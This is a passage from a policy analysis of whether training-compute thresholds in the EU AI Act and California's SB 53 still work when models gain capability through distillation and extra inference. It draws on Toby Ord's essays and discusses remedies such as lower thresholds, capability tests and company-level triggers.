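Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used six times the limit, so the limit would have stopped it. Phi-4-reasoning learned largely from o3-mini's chains of thought, and its reinforcement learning used less than a thousandth of the limit. The limit would therefore restrict large-scale reinforcement learning much more than distillation, unless inspectors also counted the compute used to generate the training data.

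### Ord's argument about inference after release

Ord first argued in February 2025 that longer thinking could undermine these thresholds, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. If a model can do better by computing more for each answer, one trained below a threshold may perform like one trained above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷.

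The essay also gave a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth a 0.7 order-of-magnitude (about fivefold) increase in training. By that rule, the model in his example would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still well above California's threshold.

Ord softened his wording when he revised the essay for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, in October 2025. In the February version, he warned that longer thinking could "derail the current paradigm" of governance through training thresholds, and headed the discussion "Breaking the strategy". In October, he wrote that longer thinking could "potentially undermine" such measures, and changed "Breaking" in the heading to "Complicate". He added that regulators should not necessarily abandon the thresholds.

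How much inference a developer needs depends on how far the model's training compute is below the threshold. Ruiloba Portilla found that on GPQA Diamond, using 14 times as many tokens made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. If that rate held everywhere, a model would need the following increases in tokens to match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Training compute | Fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP | Extra inference needed |
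|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | one half | about 2 times |
| 10²⁵ | one tenth | 14 times |
| 10²⁴ | one hundredth | about 200 times |
| 10²³ | one thousandth | about 2,700 times |

The first two rows are plausible for many tasks. The third is near the upper end of what Villalobos and Atkinson thought a combination of techniques could save. They expected savings as large as the fourth only where checking an answer takes little computation. In Ord's example, run-time computation also makes up for a thousandfold cut in training, so the example is realistic for some programming tasks and formal proofs but not for most other work.

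The extra computation also limits how many people can use the stronger version. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP under the Chinchilla rule has about 91 billion parameters, so an ordinary answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. With 10,000 times as much inference, each answer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Giving one such answer to each of 300 million users would take more than five times the computation needed to train the 10²⁷ FLOP model, while a thousand such answers would take less than 2% of the computation used to train the 10²⁴ FLOP model.

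Ord expects the problem to appear first in a few important tasks, where someone could afford to use 100,000 times as much inference. His example is someone who has stolen a model's weights and wants information about chemical or biological weapons. They would need only a few good answers, so the high cost of each one would do little to stop them.

### When developers use the extra inference in training

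Inference during training mostly counts towards the thresholds. When a developer has a model think for a long time and trains on the results, the EU rules count the compute used to generate those results if they are private. Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Ord cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, and estimates that post-training used about 10²⁶ FLOP, which alone would bring the model to about California's threshold.

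Ord worries that a company could secretly improve a model over many rounds of training inside its own laboratory, and that outsiders would learn how capable it was only on release. He argues that the EU threshold would not prevent this, because it requires oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. He thinks the repeated training could also speed up progress, though he notes that it may stop working after a few rounds.

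The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" more broadly, to include models that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes training data for a commercial chatbot might qualify, but one used only for research probably would not. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the AI Act.

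Early notification offers some protection, because a provider that expects a model to cross the threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training begins. But the provider reports only its estimate of the training compute and how it made that estimate, so the Commission doesn't necessarily learn what the model can do.

### Why the thresholds remain useful

In response to Ord, Ruiloba Portilla argues that a model's training limits how much extra inference can improve its performance, because longer thinking eventually stops helping. He therefore considers Ord's jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ less likely, though he warns that this may not always hold.

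Ord accepts much of this. He notes that current methods often reach plateaus that no amount of extra computation can overcome, and that getting past them takes substantial research. Heavily trained models can think for longer too, so he expects the most capable systems to remain above the thresholds.

This is a good argument for using a threshold to find the leading models, but a weaker one for using it to find every model with a particular dangerous capability. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is the first that can help with a certain kind of attack. A year later, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may be able to do the same by thinking 14 times as long. The attack will be just as dangerous then, even though the leading model will have improved.

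The plateaus may also be higher than Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest, because the data leave out repeated sampling, which can help a lot when a computer can check the answers.

### Capability tests at different budgets

Regulators could test what a model can do instead of estimating it from training compute, but the result depends on how much compute the model may use during the test. In a chart from ARC Prize that Forethought reproduces, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI puzzles in one setting and about 88% in a more expensive one. A law that applied to any model scoring above 50% on ARC-AGI-2 would not cover Gemini 3 Pro on its own, which scored 31%, but would cover it when used with Poetiq's more expensive program, which scored 54%.

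On other tests, extra compute makes less difference. In the AIMO-2 rerun, o3-preview solved only four more of the 50 problems at its highest compute setting than at its lowest. Because the gain varies between tests, a tester can't run a model at low compute and add a standard correction.

Rare successes are particularly easy to miss. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and an attacker can recognise a success. A tester who allows ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 500 has a 99% chance of at least one.

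Testing a model at several inference compute budgets would show whether its score is still rising. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. The main difficulty is cost. A test of 120 puzzles costs about $97 at Gemini 3 Pro's price and about $3,700 with Poetiq's program. Using a hundred times as much computation as Poetiq's program would cost about $370,000 if the price rose in proportion. Even after such a test, somebody might find a better way to use the same budget.

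Deciding whose run-time compute should count is also hard. A developer knows how much compute it used for training, but after release many customers run the model for different purposes. If the weights are public, anyone with enough processors can run it, and the developer may never find out. Ord points out that inference can be spread over many data centres, whereas training benefits from having the processors in one place. An inspector who watches only the largest sites could therefore miss much of the inference.

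### Four ways to change the triggers

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. Legislators would have to lower California's to 10²⁵ FLOP to cover models that could match a 10²⁶ model with 14 times the inference compute, and to 10²⁴ to cover those that need about 200 times. A thousand processors of the kind described above can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so the law would then apply to many more developers.

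The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. If the aim is to regulate only the leading models, the threshold needs to rise as training runs grow, although longer thinking at run time is a reason to lower it.

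Ord suggests a compromise with two thresholds. A law could cover all models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, as well as those above 10²⁴ FLOP whose post-training prepared them to use a lot of inference. This would leave out smaller models that gain little from longer thinking. But regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, and Ord warns that the rule would be more complicated and less clear. Because most leading models are now reasoning models, the lower threshold might also apply to nearly all of them.

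Another remedy would be for the EU to count the computation used to train parent models, which would end the advantage of building a chain of models that each stay just below the threshold. But the total for a small model trained on a few thousand answers from a leading one would then include all of the leading model's training computation. A minimum cost for the new model, as in New York's June 2025 bill, would exclude the smallest cases, though any such figure is somewhat arbitrary.

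Including run-time compute in the total would be harder. In the February essay, Ord objected that the thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If run-time compute counted, the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. A model that answers millions of simple questions would also build up a huge total without becoming more capable. A limit on the computation for each task would avoid that problem, but an operator could evade it by splitting a task into parts or storing notes beforehand.

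Capability triggers address the danger more directly, and could cover a small model that performs well because of distillation or long reasoning at run time. The Commission can already designate such models. Ord notes that SB 53 has no equivalent, so California would have to change the law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators on whom the law should cover.

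The drawback is that regulators can test a model's capabilities only once it exists, while they can know its planned training compute before the run starts. They also have to choose the tests and the budgets, and developers can dispute both. For now, the easily measured compute threshold is getting more attention. According to LexisNexis, the Commission's internal plan for 2026 included the compute review but gave low priority to work on its systemic-risk criteria.

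Company-level triggers apply to a developer as a whole, so they can cover models it uses only internally, and the developer doesn't have to sort its computation into training, synthetic data and answers to users. Ord thinks the risk of secret progress may strengthen the case for company-level triggers. He also recommends requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

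Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that pass both its compute test and its revenue test. The $500 million revenue test excludes companies that the compute test alone would cover, such as a new laboratory with wealthy investors and few customers. A law that covered companies passing either test would include that laboratory, but also large companies whose models pose little risk. Neither version would cover a small firm that ran somebody else's open model with thousands of times the usual inference.
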